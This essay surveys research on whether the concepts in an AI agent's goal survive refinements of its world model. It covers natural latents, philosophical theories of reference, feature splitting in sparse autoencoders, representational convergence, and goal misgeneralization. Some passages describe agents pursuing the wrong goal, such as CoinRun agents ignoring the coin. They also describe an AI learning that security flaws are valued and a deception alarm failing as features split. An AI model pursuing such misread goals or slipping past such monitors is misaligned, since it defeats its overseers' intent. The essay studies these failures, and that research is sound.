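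In this example, an agent notices ten features from the start. At first it can fetch only ordinary red cubes and blue eggs. Then it acquires tools that let it alter one feature of an object, then two, and so on. The table shows how many agreed patterns are within the agent's reach, first for readings that go by a single feature and then for the tolerant readings that require between three and eight features of a red cube.

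| What the agent can do | Reachable patterns | Agreed, single-feature readings | Agreed, tolerant readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch ordinary objects | 2 | 2 (100%) | 2 (100%) |
| Alter one feature | 22 | 2 (9%) | 22 (100%) |
| Alter up to two | 112 | 2 (2%) | 112 (100%) |
| Alter up to three | 352 | 2 (0.6%) | 112 (32%) |
| Alter any number | 1,024 | 2 (0.2%) | 112 (11%) |

The agreement region is the same in every row, with two patterns for the single-feature readings and 112 for the tolerant ones. With single-feature readings, the first tool reduces agreement from complete to 9%. With tolerant readings, the first two tools do not lower the ratio, but the third cuts it by two-thirds, so designers who had watched the agent use only the first two would have had no warning of the drop.

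One reader of Alexander's essay made a similar point about history. Nobody a few hundred years ago had to decide about factory farming or wiring brains for pleasure, because nobody could do either. The reader argued that each technology that extends what people can do needs new norms, and that the old ones stop being the right tool without becoming false. Another reader, more conservative, declined to choose between two repugnant options in a thought experiment, and wanted people to steer the world away from such choices and gradually widen the range of situations in which a moral answer exists.

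A cautious agent can still act when the ratio is low if its readings agree on at least one good option. But it gives up more by being cautious as its reach grows. Suppose the reachable patterns' scores on one reading are independent draws from a normal distribution. On average, the best of two patterns is 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 112 is 2.5 above it and the best of 1,024 is 3.2 above it. By that reading, an agent with every tool, which can reach all 1,024 patterns, gives up 2.6 standard deviations if it keeps to two agreed patterns, but only 0.7 if it has 112. The agent's owner will be more tempted to switch off its caution in the first case.

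To keep the ratio up, the trainer has to supply evidence as fast as the agent acquires tools. If the goal is one of the ten single features, four well-chosen labels are enough to identify it, and no disagreement remains about any pattern, including those the agent can't yet make. If the agent allows every interpretation that fits the labels, the trainer would have to label 20 patterns when the agent gets its first tool and 1,022 by the time it has them all.

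## Which concepts should survive a change of world model?

If a trainer can't supply labels as fast as an agent gains distinctions and tools, it helps to state the goal in concepts that the agent's later models will still contain. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* that certain concepts must be expressible in every model that makes the same predictions and fully explains them. Philosophers of science have looked for a similar guarantee for words such as "atom" and "oxygen".

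### Temperature at two ends of a container

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of the gas in a sealed container. The observables *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the exact states of the molecules in two well-separated parts of the gas. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every combination of these states, but they may explain those probabilities with different latent variables, which are quantities that aren't directly observed. Alice uses temperature as her latent variable.

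Temperature is a natural latent, which means it is a latent variable that meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that the observables are independent once we know the latent variable. Once we know the temperature of a gas, we learn nothing more about the molecules at one end by studying those at the other, because many collisions have scrambled the details. The second is redundancy, which means that each observable alone is enough to work out the latent variable. For example, a thermometer at either end gives the temperature of the whole gas.

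Many variables satisfy only one of the two conditions, mediation and redundancy. The exact state of the left part of the gas mediates trivially, because once we know it, we have nothing more to predict about the left part. But it isn't redundant, because nobody could work it out from the right part. Whether the gas is above 20°C is redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because among gases above 20°C, a very hot left part still goes with a very hot right part.

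Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that any mediator determines every redundant variable. The exact version has a short proof. Let *M* be a mediator and *R* a redundant variable, so that *R* = *f*(*X*₁) = *g*(*X*₂) for some functions *f* and *g*. Once we fix the value of *M*, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, and so are *f*(*X*₁) and *g*(*X*₂). But these two are always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. So *R* is constant for each value of *M*, which means that *M* determines *R*.

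The theorem applies to Bob because Wentworth and Lorell assume that his latent variables, whatever they are, explain all the dependence between the two parts of the gas. This makes his variables a mediator. Since temperature is redundant, anyone who knows the values of Bob's variables can calculate the temperature, even if Bob has no word for it.

The converse also holds. Suppose Alice uses a mediating variable and wants a guarantee that it can be calculated from Bob's variables, whatever they are. Bob might use the exact state of the left part as his latent variable, so hers must be a function of *X*₁. He might instead use the right part, so hers must also be a function of *X*₂. Her variable is then redundant as well as mediating, which makes it a natural latent. Other mediators may still translate into Bob's model, but this isn't guaranteed.

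A natural latent doesn't always exist. An exact one requires some fact about *X*₁ that always matches some fact about *X*₂, with everything else about them independent. The red cubes and blue eggs meet this requirement if the observables are colour and texture. Red always goes with smooth, so either feature is enough to identify an object's kind. If a red furred cube has any chance of appearing, the match is no longer exact, so splitting a concept of this sort means losing that redundancy.

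### Two thousand tosses of a biased coin

Exact matches are rare outside toy examples, but the theorem tolerates small errors. Wentworth and Lorell measure these errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the latent variable that remains after seeing one observable. The mediation error measures how far the observables are from being independent given the latent variable.

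In their worked example, Carol tosses a biased coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which is in effect whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. At the start, she considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, because the second batch will almost always have the same median as the first.

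The medians are likely to differ only if the coin is close to fair. A batch of 1,000 tosses is enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, and the chance that the bias lies within 0.03 of one half is 0.06. In that range the median is about as uncertain as a fair toss, so the average uncertainty should be around 0.06 bits, and the full calculation gives 0.058. According to the theorem, a mediator determines a redundant variable to within the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. The coin's bias therefore determines Carol's median to within about 0.12 bits.

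The median isn't itself a natural latent. Two coins can both favour heads while one gives about 900 heads in every batch and the other about 550, so knowing the median does not make the batches independent. The bias does better, because the batches are exactly independent given the bias, and either batch gives a good estimate of it.

The proven error bound grows with the number of observables, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping them, for example by treating 1,000 rolls of a loaded die as two batches of 500. Grouping also works for cubes and eggs. Suppose the two kinds are equally common and each feature independently matches the object's kind 99% of the time. Colour alone leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the kind, but five features together leave less than 0.0001 bits. With ten features in two groups of five, kind is a very good approximate natural latent.

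Yet the ten single-feature readings of the goal agree on only two of the 1,024 possible patterns. Both are true because the errors are averages over what the agents expect to see, and mixed patterns are rare. A concept can therefore be almost certain to reappear in the next model even though interpretations of it disagree about nearly everything an agent could build.

### Concepts inside other concepts

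Temperature is a single number shared by a whole gas, but most concepts are nested, as "spaniel" is inside "dog". Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends the idea to nested concepts. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* illustrates the theory with 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters, and the clusters form two groups. A good model of the points has one variable for the centre of each group, one for the centre of each cluster and one for the shape that all the clusters share.

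A model's score on any subset of the points is the total information in all the variables that help generate that subset. This total can't be less than the information in the subset, and a perfect model reaches that minimum for every subset. If two models are perfect, each variable in one is determined by the corresponding variable in the other together with the broader variables above it. The result that two natural latents determine each other is the special case with only one shared variable.

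A perfect model exists only if a single example is enough to work out every variable above it. One point shows roughly where its cluster is but not its exact centre, so even this simple example meets the condition only approximately. According to *Condensation and relevance*, condensation and natural latents both start by assuming that agents agree on a few given observables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and both are meant to show that these agents will then share more abstract concepts.

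A related result in statistics, from Zheng and colleagues' *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025), shows that a learner can identify hidden concepts without assuming their type if the classes it sees are diverse enough. An agent that has seen only two kinds of object, whose features never vary separately, has very little of that diversity.

### When predictions change

The guarantee fully covers some refinements. If a physicist learns that gases are made of molecules, and this doesn't change her predictions about the two observables she started with, she can still express a natural latent over them in her new model. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the guarantee to check whether their work is likely to survive an unknown future theory.

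But new theories usually change some predictions. Relativity and Newtonian mechanics make different predictions about fast bodies, and those are also the bodies for which Field's two candidates for Newton's "mass" differ. So the theorem's assumption fails in the cases where an agent would most need the theorem's conclusion.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post by the theory's developers, shows that nearly equal predictions need not lead to nearly equal concepts. Suppose a cable carries a message of a million random bits. The output matches the input if the cable works and is unrelated noise if it is broken. Alice is almost certain that the cable works and gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion, to its being broken. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and gives the same tiny probability to its working.

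In Alice's model, the whole message is an approximate natural latent because it can be read at either end. In Bob's model, the two ends share almost nothing, so the natural latent is empty. Their natural latents differ by a million bits, although their predictions differ by only about 50 bits on the standard measure. Evidence as surprising as fifty heads in a row would move Bob most of the way to Alice's view.

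The post offers a partial repair by constructing each agent's latent variable from a random redraw of every observable, using its probabilities given the others. The two variables still differ by about a million bits in content, but Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value implies about the cable. A later addition proves a general version, with a bound that weakens as the number of observables grows. An agent that is unsure which of several models is right could also look for a variable that is natural whatever weights it gives them. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* proves that such a variable is natural in each model separately.

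One reader questioned whether the example reveals a fault, because a short paper with a decisive experiment can rightly lead neuroscientists to reorganise how they think about the brain, even though the paper contains far less information than the brain does. That seems right about science. If so, a goal isn't necessarily safe just because each new model predicts much the same as the last.

### Heating one end of the gas

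Suppose an agent's goal is to keep the gas at 50°C. It uses a heater to bring one end of the container to 80°C, while the other end stays at 20°C. If the heater's setting can't be inferred from the cool end, a thermometer there no longer gives the temperature at the hot end. Without that redundancy, the container as a whole no longer has a natural latent.

The goal now has two readings. The agent has achieved it exactly if it refers to the average of the two ends, but has failed at both ends if it refers to every part of the gas. Neither Alice nor Bob made a mistake, since the predictions they agreed on were for a gas that nobody disturbed. Temperature still applies on a smaller scale, because neighbouring regions within the hot end match each other, and it would apply to the whole container again once the agent switched off the heater and the gas evened out. While the heater is on, though,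 the agent has to know which reading was intended.

Even in an undisturbed gas, the theorem shows only that Bob's model contains temperature, not that temperature is his goal. Suppose people trained him by rewarding a reading of 50°C on a digital display. His model will contain both the temperature of the gas and the number on the display, and his goal could be about either. Wentworth and Lorell accept a version of this point. They say that agents who want to communicate can use words for natural latents, but still have the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

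Natural latents could still help decide which interpretations are admissible. A natural latent is the mediator with the least information, so a system with limited capacity has a reason to represent it. It also contains all the redundant information, so a system that must not depend on any one input has a reason to track it. Wentworth and Lorell expect many kinds of mind to use the same natural latents, and cite signs that different neural networks develop similar internal representations. If people name these variables too, an interpretation that refers to a natural latent is a better guess at what someone meant than "red until Tuesday".

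### Papineau's atoms and Norton's coins

Philosophers have mostly asked about words, particularly whether a word still refers to the same thing when the theory around it changes. Papineau treats a theoretical term as short for a description. For example, "atom" might mean whatever things are the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, differ between elements, and combine in simple whole-number ratios. Chemists also believe that atoms have nuclei, but their usage may not settle whether that belief is part of the definition.

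Papineau argues that such imprecision is usually harmless. Suppose the beliefs that clearly belong to a word's definition are true of only one kind of thing, and the beliefs that may or may not belong are true of it too. The word then refers to that kind of thing however anyone tightens the definition. For example, every reading of "atom" applies to all the atoms that exist.

They disagree about an imaginary particle that behaves like an atom in chemistry but has no nucleus. Papineau thinks the disagreement is unimportant, because nothing in science depends on whether atoms *must* have nuclei. An agent with a goal has less reason to dismiss imaginary cases that it can bring about. Ventilators produced patients with a beating heart and no brain function, whereas nobody can make an atom without a nucleus.

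Papineau also describes how imprecision can do harm. A definition may be too weak to pick out one thing, as when biologists found that several kinds of DNA segment met the undisputed criteria for a "gene". Or it may be so demanding that perhaps nothing meets it. People once assumed that the shortest path between two points would obey Euclid's geometry. When physicists found that it doesn't, they could say that straight lines do not exist or that straight lines are not Euclidean.

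Papineau doubts that there is a right answer about which concepts to keep when a theory changes. Scientists used to think that heat and electricity were both fluids that flowed between bodies, which they called "caloric" and "electricity", and they were wrong about both. We now say that electricity exists and caloric doesn't, although the two cases have the same structure. Papineau suspects that theorists kept the old term when they wanted to seem part of a tradition and chose a new one when they wanted to break with it. When the concept is part of a goal, there may be a better reason for the choice, because somebody wanted something from the concept, but we won't find that reason in the history of the word.

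According to Norton, some words are more stable than others because their possible referents are less crowded together. Suppose a bag holds coins that weigh about 5 grams each, and together they weigh 51 grams. We conclude that there are ten coins, because there can't be 10.2. Whole numbers are sparse, so a small error in the weight doesn't change the count. Mathematical functions, however, form a dense space. The line *y* = *x* and the curve *y* = sin *x* are almost the same near zero, but they are different functions, and even the slightest change in a description can make it refer to a different function.

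Norton considers temperature a sparse case. In the older theory of heat, a body at a fixed temperature has a fixed energy. In statistical physics, its energy fluctuates, and the probability of an energy *E* at temperature *T* is proportional to exp(−*E*/*kT*), where *k* is a constant. For anything large enough to see, the fluctuations are too small to notice. In both theories, the same number determines whether two bodies will stay unchanged when they touch, and Norton finds nothing else nearby that the word could refer to.

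The argument is convincing for temperature but less so for mass, which Norton treats in the same way. Norton compares the two theories of mass only at low speeds, where both apply, and concludes that they refer to the same property of the Moon. But low speeds are the familiar cases, where any two interpretations agree by definition. An agent choosing between a heavy slow load and a light fast one needs an interpretation of mass that also covers high speeds.

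Norton also admits that there is no simple recipe for telling whether a space is sparse. Realists, who think that successive theories get closer to the truth about the world, will tend to find it sparse, and antirealists will tend to find it dense, so Norton expects no resolution. Natural latents offer a test that depends less on whether one is a realist. Any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so if temperature is one, it has no rival with slightly different content. The test is reliable only to the extent that people agree about predictions, which they can check by measurement.

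### Priestley's recipe for oxygen

In 1774, Joseph Priestley focused sunlight on mercuric oxide and collected a gas that he judged "five or six times better than common air" for breathing and burning. He called it dephlogisticated air because he thought that burning things released a substance called phlogiston and that this gas contained none. Phlogiston does not exist, but Priestley seems to have been referring to oxygen.

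In *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, Hao argues that a scientist fixes what a term refers to by combining the thing's effects with a detailed description of the experiment in which they occur. Anyone who follows Priestley's instructions today will still get oxygen, and it will still make a candle burn brightly. On this account, "phlogiston" doesn't refer to anything, because burning objects release nothing in the way the theory required, however carefully one describes the experiment.

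The same approach covers early work on electrons. Physicists thought that electrons had an exact position and speed at every moment. According to quantum mechanics, they don't, but a cloud chamber, which shows the tracks of charged particles, is too coarse for the difference to appear. Within that set-up, electrons behave as the physicists described, and the instructions for building the chamber still work. Hao contrasts this approach with a proposal by Rivat, who ties a description to the range of conditions in which its theory is accurate. Rivat's proposal works for the electron but not for Priestley, whose theory of the gas was wrong under all conditions.

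On Hao's view, once someone has used an experiment to fix a word's reference, the experiment is no longer part of the word's meaning. Even if all the first cloud chambers were in the northern hemisphere, "electron" still refers to electrons in the southern one. This would be very useful for a goal, because the goal would then apply beyond its familiar cases without any new label.

Pointing at an example doesn't settle which kind a word refers to, which philosophers call the qua problem. If someone points at a furry animal and says "cat", the word could cover cats, furry things or everything with four legs. Hao's solution is for the speaker to associate the word with effects that all members of one kind, and nothing else, have in the experiment. That was enough for Priestley, because only one kind of gas turned out to fit. It isn't enough for a trainer pointing at red cubes. In her training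 set, the red objects are exactly the cubes and also exactly the smooth things, so redness meets Hao's condition for more than one kind.

### Translating an AI's features into a person's

All these arguments concern whether an old concept has a counterpart in the new model. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, ask what happens to values when it does. In their setting, a person judges an AI system's behaviour by a list of features. The value of the behaviour is the sum, over all features, of the feature's strength times its weight, which is how much the person likes it. The AI has to infer the weights from the person's feedback, but that feedback depends on the features the person *believes* are present, which may differ from the real ones.

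Suppose a child's rating of a story depends on how strongly it features rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons, with a fixed weight for each. The child's ratings of four well-chosen stories are enough to find all four weights. In Lang and Forré's example, the ratings are −3, 1, 0 and 4, which give weights of −2, 2, 1 and −1. The AI can then predict how the child would rate any other story.

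Some feedback leaves the weights open. Lang and Forré define the ambiguity as the set of all differences between the true values and other values that fit the feedback, and prove that it equals

Λ(ker *E* ∩ *V*)

Here *V* contains the weightings the AI considers possible, ker *E* contains the changes in weights that would leave the feedback unchanged, and Λ converts a change in weights into a change in the value of the AI's actual behaviour. The ambiguity is zero if the real features of everything the AI could do are combinations of the features the person believed were present in the examples.

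In another of their examples, a reviewer rates four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Because the reviewer believes that none of the four has a flaw, the feedback is consistent with any weight on flaws, including a positive one, and an AI could conclude that flaws are good. Adding a fifth piece of code with a flaw that the reviewer notices removes the ambiguity. This works even if the reviewer still misses the first flaw, as long as the AI knows that the reviewer missed it.

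An AI usually won't know the person's features. Lang and Forré show that it can use its own features instead if each of the person's features is a weighted sum of the AI's. This linear translation must be right both for what the AI did and for what the person believed it did. The AI's model can then represent the person's true values.

They also prove that the ambiguity in the AI's model is at least as large as that in the person's. If the AI's model has no ambiguity, any weights that fit the feedback give the correct values. If it has some, a perfect translation ensures only that the correct values are among the candidates.

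In the cubes and eggs example, suppose a trainer thinks only in terms of colour and gives a smooth red cube a 1. In her model, that sets the weight on redness to 1. The AI's model has features for redness, smoothness and cubeness, so the AI can translate into her model by ignoring the last two. But in the AI's model, any three weights that add up to 1 fit her feedback. If she also gives a 1 to a red furred cube and to a red smooth egg, the only remaining solution is a weight of 1 on redness and 0 on the others. The AI's model can express what she wants, but it can also express more alternatives, so the AI needs more evidence to identify her goal.

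### Temperature, death and happiness

These criteria give clear verdicts on temperature and mixed ones on death and happiness:

| Concept | Observables | Is it a natural latent over them? |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of an undisturbed gas | The states of two distant parts | Yes, very nearly |
| Temperature of a gas with a heater at one end | The same | No, though it is within each small region |
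| Being alive or dead, without machines | Whether the heart beats and whether the brain works | Yes, apart from a few minutes |
| Being alive or dead, on a ventilator | The same | No |
| Happiness | Smiles and answers to a survey | Only roughly |

Temperature meets every criterion. It is a natural latent in any gas at equilibrium, Norton finds no close rival for it, and it kept its role when statistical physics replaced the older theory. An agent can still heat one end of the gas so that it no longer has a single temperature, but this change is easy to describe, and the person who set the goal can then specify a temperature for each end.

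Death used to pass almost as well, because if either the heart or the brain had stopped for good, the other had too. Ventilators changed this by keeping hearts beating after the brain had stopped. In Papineau's terms, the undisputed beliefs about death turned out to fit more than one condition. Disputed patients are still rare, so "dead" remains an excellent concept for predicting and describing, but it is dangerous to give it without further instructions to an agent that runs an intensive care unit.

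Happiness survives a change of world model least well, because its usual signs were never interchangeable. Even if two measures of happiness had normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.9, the spread of scores on one measure among people with the same score on the other would still be 44% as wide as in the whole population. The signs already diverge without any machine built to separate them. For example, Alexander's three ways of asking about happiness rank different parts of the world first.

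We can find a natural latent close to happiness by choosing the observables more narrowly. If a long questionnaire asks about life satisfaction in a hundred ways, its two halves will give nearly the same score, much as Carol's two batches of tosses did. The same may be true of two weeks of smiles, or of two blood samples taken a minute apart. Each pair of observables then has its own natural latent, and a good enough model of people would contain them all. The theorem gives no basis for treating one of them as happiness, so an agent told to maximise happiness would have to pick one or find some way to weigh them.

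## What do experiments with trained AI systems show?

Whether a concept survives a finer world model is partly an empirical question, which researchers can now study in neural networks. They can describe one network in increasing detail, compare the concepts of different networks, and observe how a network behaves when features that always occurred together no longer do. Each of these experiments tests only part of the argument about agreement between interpretations.

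### One feature in larger and larger dictionaries

A neural network's activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, most of which mean little on their own. Researchers interpret the list with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is called a feature, and ideally it corresponds to something people can name, such as jazz or potatoes. Researchers choose the dictionary's size, so they can describe the same network coarsely or finely.

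In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found that features split as the dictionary grows. One feature responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three features replaced it, one for the letters, one for the digits and one for encoded text. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a clean split as one in which the narrow features hardly overlap and together cover the same cases as the broad one. A clean split is therefore a refinement.

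Many splits are less tidy. In *absorption*, which Chanin and colleagues studied in *A is for Absorption* (2024), a broad feature survives but stops responding to cases that a narrower feature has taken over. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a clear example from a model that turns text into numbers for search engines. The table shows how often each feature responded to inputs with a given beginning:

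| Input begins with | "a" feature, 512 entries | "a" feature, 2,048 entries | Narrower feature, 2,048 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ah | 100% | 100% | none listed |
| ab | 96% | 24% | 87% |
| ap | 88% | 34% | 89% |
| as | 99% | 39% | 78% |

In the larger dictionary, the "a" feature misses three-quarters of the inputs that begin with "ab", but it is unchanged on inputs that begin with "ah". If an engineer had built an alarm on a feature for deception, and a larger dictionary absorbed part of that feature in the same way, the alarm would stop responding to some of the cases it was built for. This would not happen with the pullback, which keeps every old case.

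As the dictionary grew further, up to 131,072 entries, the broad "a" feature came back. Peng and colleagues' theory predicts this. In their theory, a network has a fixed stock of basic features, and larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. A medium-sized dictionary has room for some combinations of a broad feature with a narrow one, while a large dictionary can list the two separately.

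### Does splitting come from the network or the tool?

Much of it seems to come from the sparse autoencoder itself. It has to describe each input with few features, and this can favour features that stand for combinations. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features, one for each colour and shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary of nine features, one for each combination, needs only one, even though the network has no separate feature for blue squares.

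Peng and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation. They originally allowed their small dictionaries 32 active features per text and their largest ones 128. When they raised the small dictionaries' limit to 128, the broad "a" feature no longer faded and returned. *C²R* (2026) also attributes splitting and absorption to the training objective, because that objective evaluates each input separately. It reports that changing the objective reduces both problems without making the description less accurate.

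A loose limit can also cause problems. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), small networks learned a task with a known maximum number of meaningful features. As the dictionary grew, the number of features found levelled off if there was enough pressure to use few of them, but kept rising if that pressure was very weak.

But some splitting has a cause in the network. Language models appear to represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which takes up two dimensions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that if a feature has more dimensions than the autoencoder may use at once, an accurate dictionary has to break the feature into many pieces. The pieces are artificial, but they reflect a structure in the network that a single direction can't describe. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), warns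 that a dictionary's accuracy alone cannot settle such cases, which require separate evidence about the network.

Leask and colleagues inserted features from large dictionaries into smaller ones, mostly for the language model GPT-2 Small. Some features improved the description, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others repeated what the smaller dictionary already contained, in finer or combined form. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Leask and colleagues concluded that no dictionary size gives the one true list of features and advised researchers to choose a size to suit the task.

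Peng and colleagues are more optimistic, and their results are the best evidence so far that many concepts survive a finer description. About 70% of the features in their 4,096-entry dictionaries had a counterpart in every larger dictionary. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, the share was 26% to 59%, compared with at most 15% for an older method that doesn't favour short descriptions.

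Two features counted as counterparts if their directions had a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. But Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that features can have identical directions and never be active on the same input, or have unrelated directions and always be active together. A goal concerns which cases count, so comparing when features are active is the better test. By that test, 60% of features persisted in one of Peng and colleagues' models and 66% in the other, again with a threshold of 0.7. At a correlation of 0.7, one feature explains only about half the variation in the other, so two features counted as the same may still differ in their activity on many texts.

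The theory is also limited, because Peng and colleagues' main theorem assumes that any two basic features sometimes occur apart. They point out that no method could disentangle two features that always occur together. The redness and smoothness of the cubes always occur together, so the theorem does not apply to the concepts whose interpretations are most likely to diverge.

In all these experiments, the researchers' description becomes finer while the network and the sort of text it reads stay the same. The results matter to anyone who wants to state a goal or a safety rule in terms of a network's features, but they don't show what happens when the network itself learns a new distinction.

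### Do better models become more alike?

Another group of studies compares networks of different ability. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve, whatever data they learn from. If so, a goal stated in one capable model's concepts should be easier to carry over to the next.

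Huh and colleagues measured agreement between two models by listing the pictures each model treats as most similar to a given picture, then counting how many appear on both lists. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a range of tasks agreed with each other more than those that did badly. Better language models, reading only captions, also agreed more with vision models that saw only the pictures. But agreement between language and vision models reached only 0.16, where 1 would mean identical lists, and Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 should count as high.

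One proposed explanation for this convergence is that each additional task rules out representations that can't handle it, much as a trainer's labels rule out interpretations of a goal. Such convergence wouldn't contradict the contraction proof, because these models get more evidence as they grow.

Four studies from 2026 have since reached conflicting conclusions about what converges. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that large networks can look alike by chance, because they have more dimensions and more layers to compare. They corrected the scores of 204 pairs of models for this effect, which they estimated by shuffling the captions so that each picture was paired with the wrong one. For one standard measure, which compares the similarities between all items at once, the correction reduced the correlation between the score and the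 language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure that compares lists of nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models come to agree on which things are close to each other but not on the overall arrangement.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the same models and enlarged the collection of pictures and captions. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours when the collection had 1,024 items, but 0.8% when it had 15 million. In a small collection, both models match a car with another car because it contains nothing closer. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make.

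In the larger collections, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours, so the drop was specific to comparisons between vision and language. Agreement between vision and language models held steady when the list of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1% of all items. The two kinds of model therefore agree about broad categories but not about fine distinctions within them. Longer captions increased agreement only up to a few hundred words. Koepke and colleagues found that among the most recent language models, better reasoning no longer comes with closer agreement with vision models.

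In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues replied to Gröger and colleagues that agreement between models extends beyond close neighbours. They linked all the items in each model by the shortest possible network and counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also rose with ability, but weakened as they required the links' lengths to match more closely.

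*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), the newest study, argues that the others disagree mostly because their tests differ in strictness. About 88% of the links shared in You and colleagues' comparison join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this test largely repeats an easier one. The fall that Koepke and colleagues observed comes at least partly from testing shorter and shorter distances. Shi and colleagues also traced some of the decline in Gröger and colleagues' overall measure to picking the best-matching pair of layers. The trend kept its direction at a fixed layer, so overall convergence is still an open question.

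Koepke and colleagues' result looks the most like a shrinking region of agreement, because two models that agree on coarse distinctions disagree on fine ones. But neither model learned anything during the experiment. The researchers only asked finer questions, and those questions were about similarity rather than value.

### Convergence on values and unusual inputs

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary photographs and captions. Huh and colleagues doubted that it extends to abstract ideas, and asked how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Even a very capable vision model might have no counterpart to such a concept.

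*The Indra Representation Hypothesis for Multimodal Alignment* (2026) cites work by Bürger and colleagues, who found a similar two-dimensional representation of truth in language models of various sizes and families. This is encouraging for honesty, which depends partly on whether a system can tell what is true. But it doesn't show that the same models share a concept of comfort or fairness, which people themselves interpret in several ways.

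Similar concepts also don't necessarily lead to similar decisions. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity of the models' internal activity was 0.875 before they reached a decision and 0.274 afterwards. The first figure is limited evidence of shared concepts, because untrained networks with random settings were even more alike. Still, the comparison suggests that models can represent a problem similarly and then process it differently.

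*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection that applies to goals. Suppose an internal state is active for horses and also for cows on a dark night. It could represent horses, with some mistakes, or it could correctly represent "horses or cows on a dark night". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Even if two models had matching states, the match would not show which of these the states represent. The paper suggests looking at what a system uses a representation for.

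Researchers have studied unusual inputs less. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measures how much vision models agree on each image and finds that researchers can use this measure to pick images on which vision and language models agree more or less. An average over a whole collection hides these differences. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tested image classifiers on microscope images and rangoli (decorative South Asian floor patterns), neither of which was among their training categories. Each classifier's activity varied more across rangoli than across images in a familiar category, and the classifiers gave the pictures many unrelated labels.

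Yet agreement can also rise on very strange inputs because networks fall back on the same default answer. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) discusses a finding by Kang and colleagues that many networks drift toward one constant answer as inputs become less familiar. The constant is roughly the best guess possible without looking at the input, so two networks with the same training data would give the same answer even if they had no shared interpretation of the input. A study that only counted matching answers would find a large region of agreement between such networks. Networks with no limit on their output can instead extend their last trend indefinitely.

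### The coin and the wall

Even networks with identical concepts could have different goals. The clearest demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs from left to right past monsters and pits to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so getting the coin and going to the far right earned the same reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still ran skilfully past the obstacles, but they often missed the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

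The agents made this mistake less often when some of the training levels had the coin in a random place, and adding more such levels made it rarer still. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere in it, so the varied levels don't have to cover every position. As with the red furred cube, a modest number of cases that separated the two features was enough to rule out the wrong interpretation, and the right one then applied far beyond those cases.

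D'Amour, Heller and colleagues had already shown in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that the problem extends well beyond games. They repeatedly trained models for tasks such as medical imaging and language processing, changing little except the random starting point. Models with equal scores on ordinary test data could behave quite differently under new conditions, such as when given photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026), groups of networks that performed equally well differed in how similar the networks within each group were internally.

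Later methods make use of this ambiguity. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, in which a network learns several rules for labelling the same data at once. Each rule must fit the training labels, but the rules must differ as much as possible on new, unlabelled examples. A person then labels a few of those examples, and the system keeps the rule that fits best. Armstrong described a similar test in his conversation with Filan. The training pictures show smiling people with the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The system is then given pictures in which the face and the word don't match, and it has to produce both interpretations of its reward.

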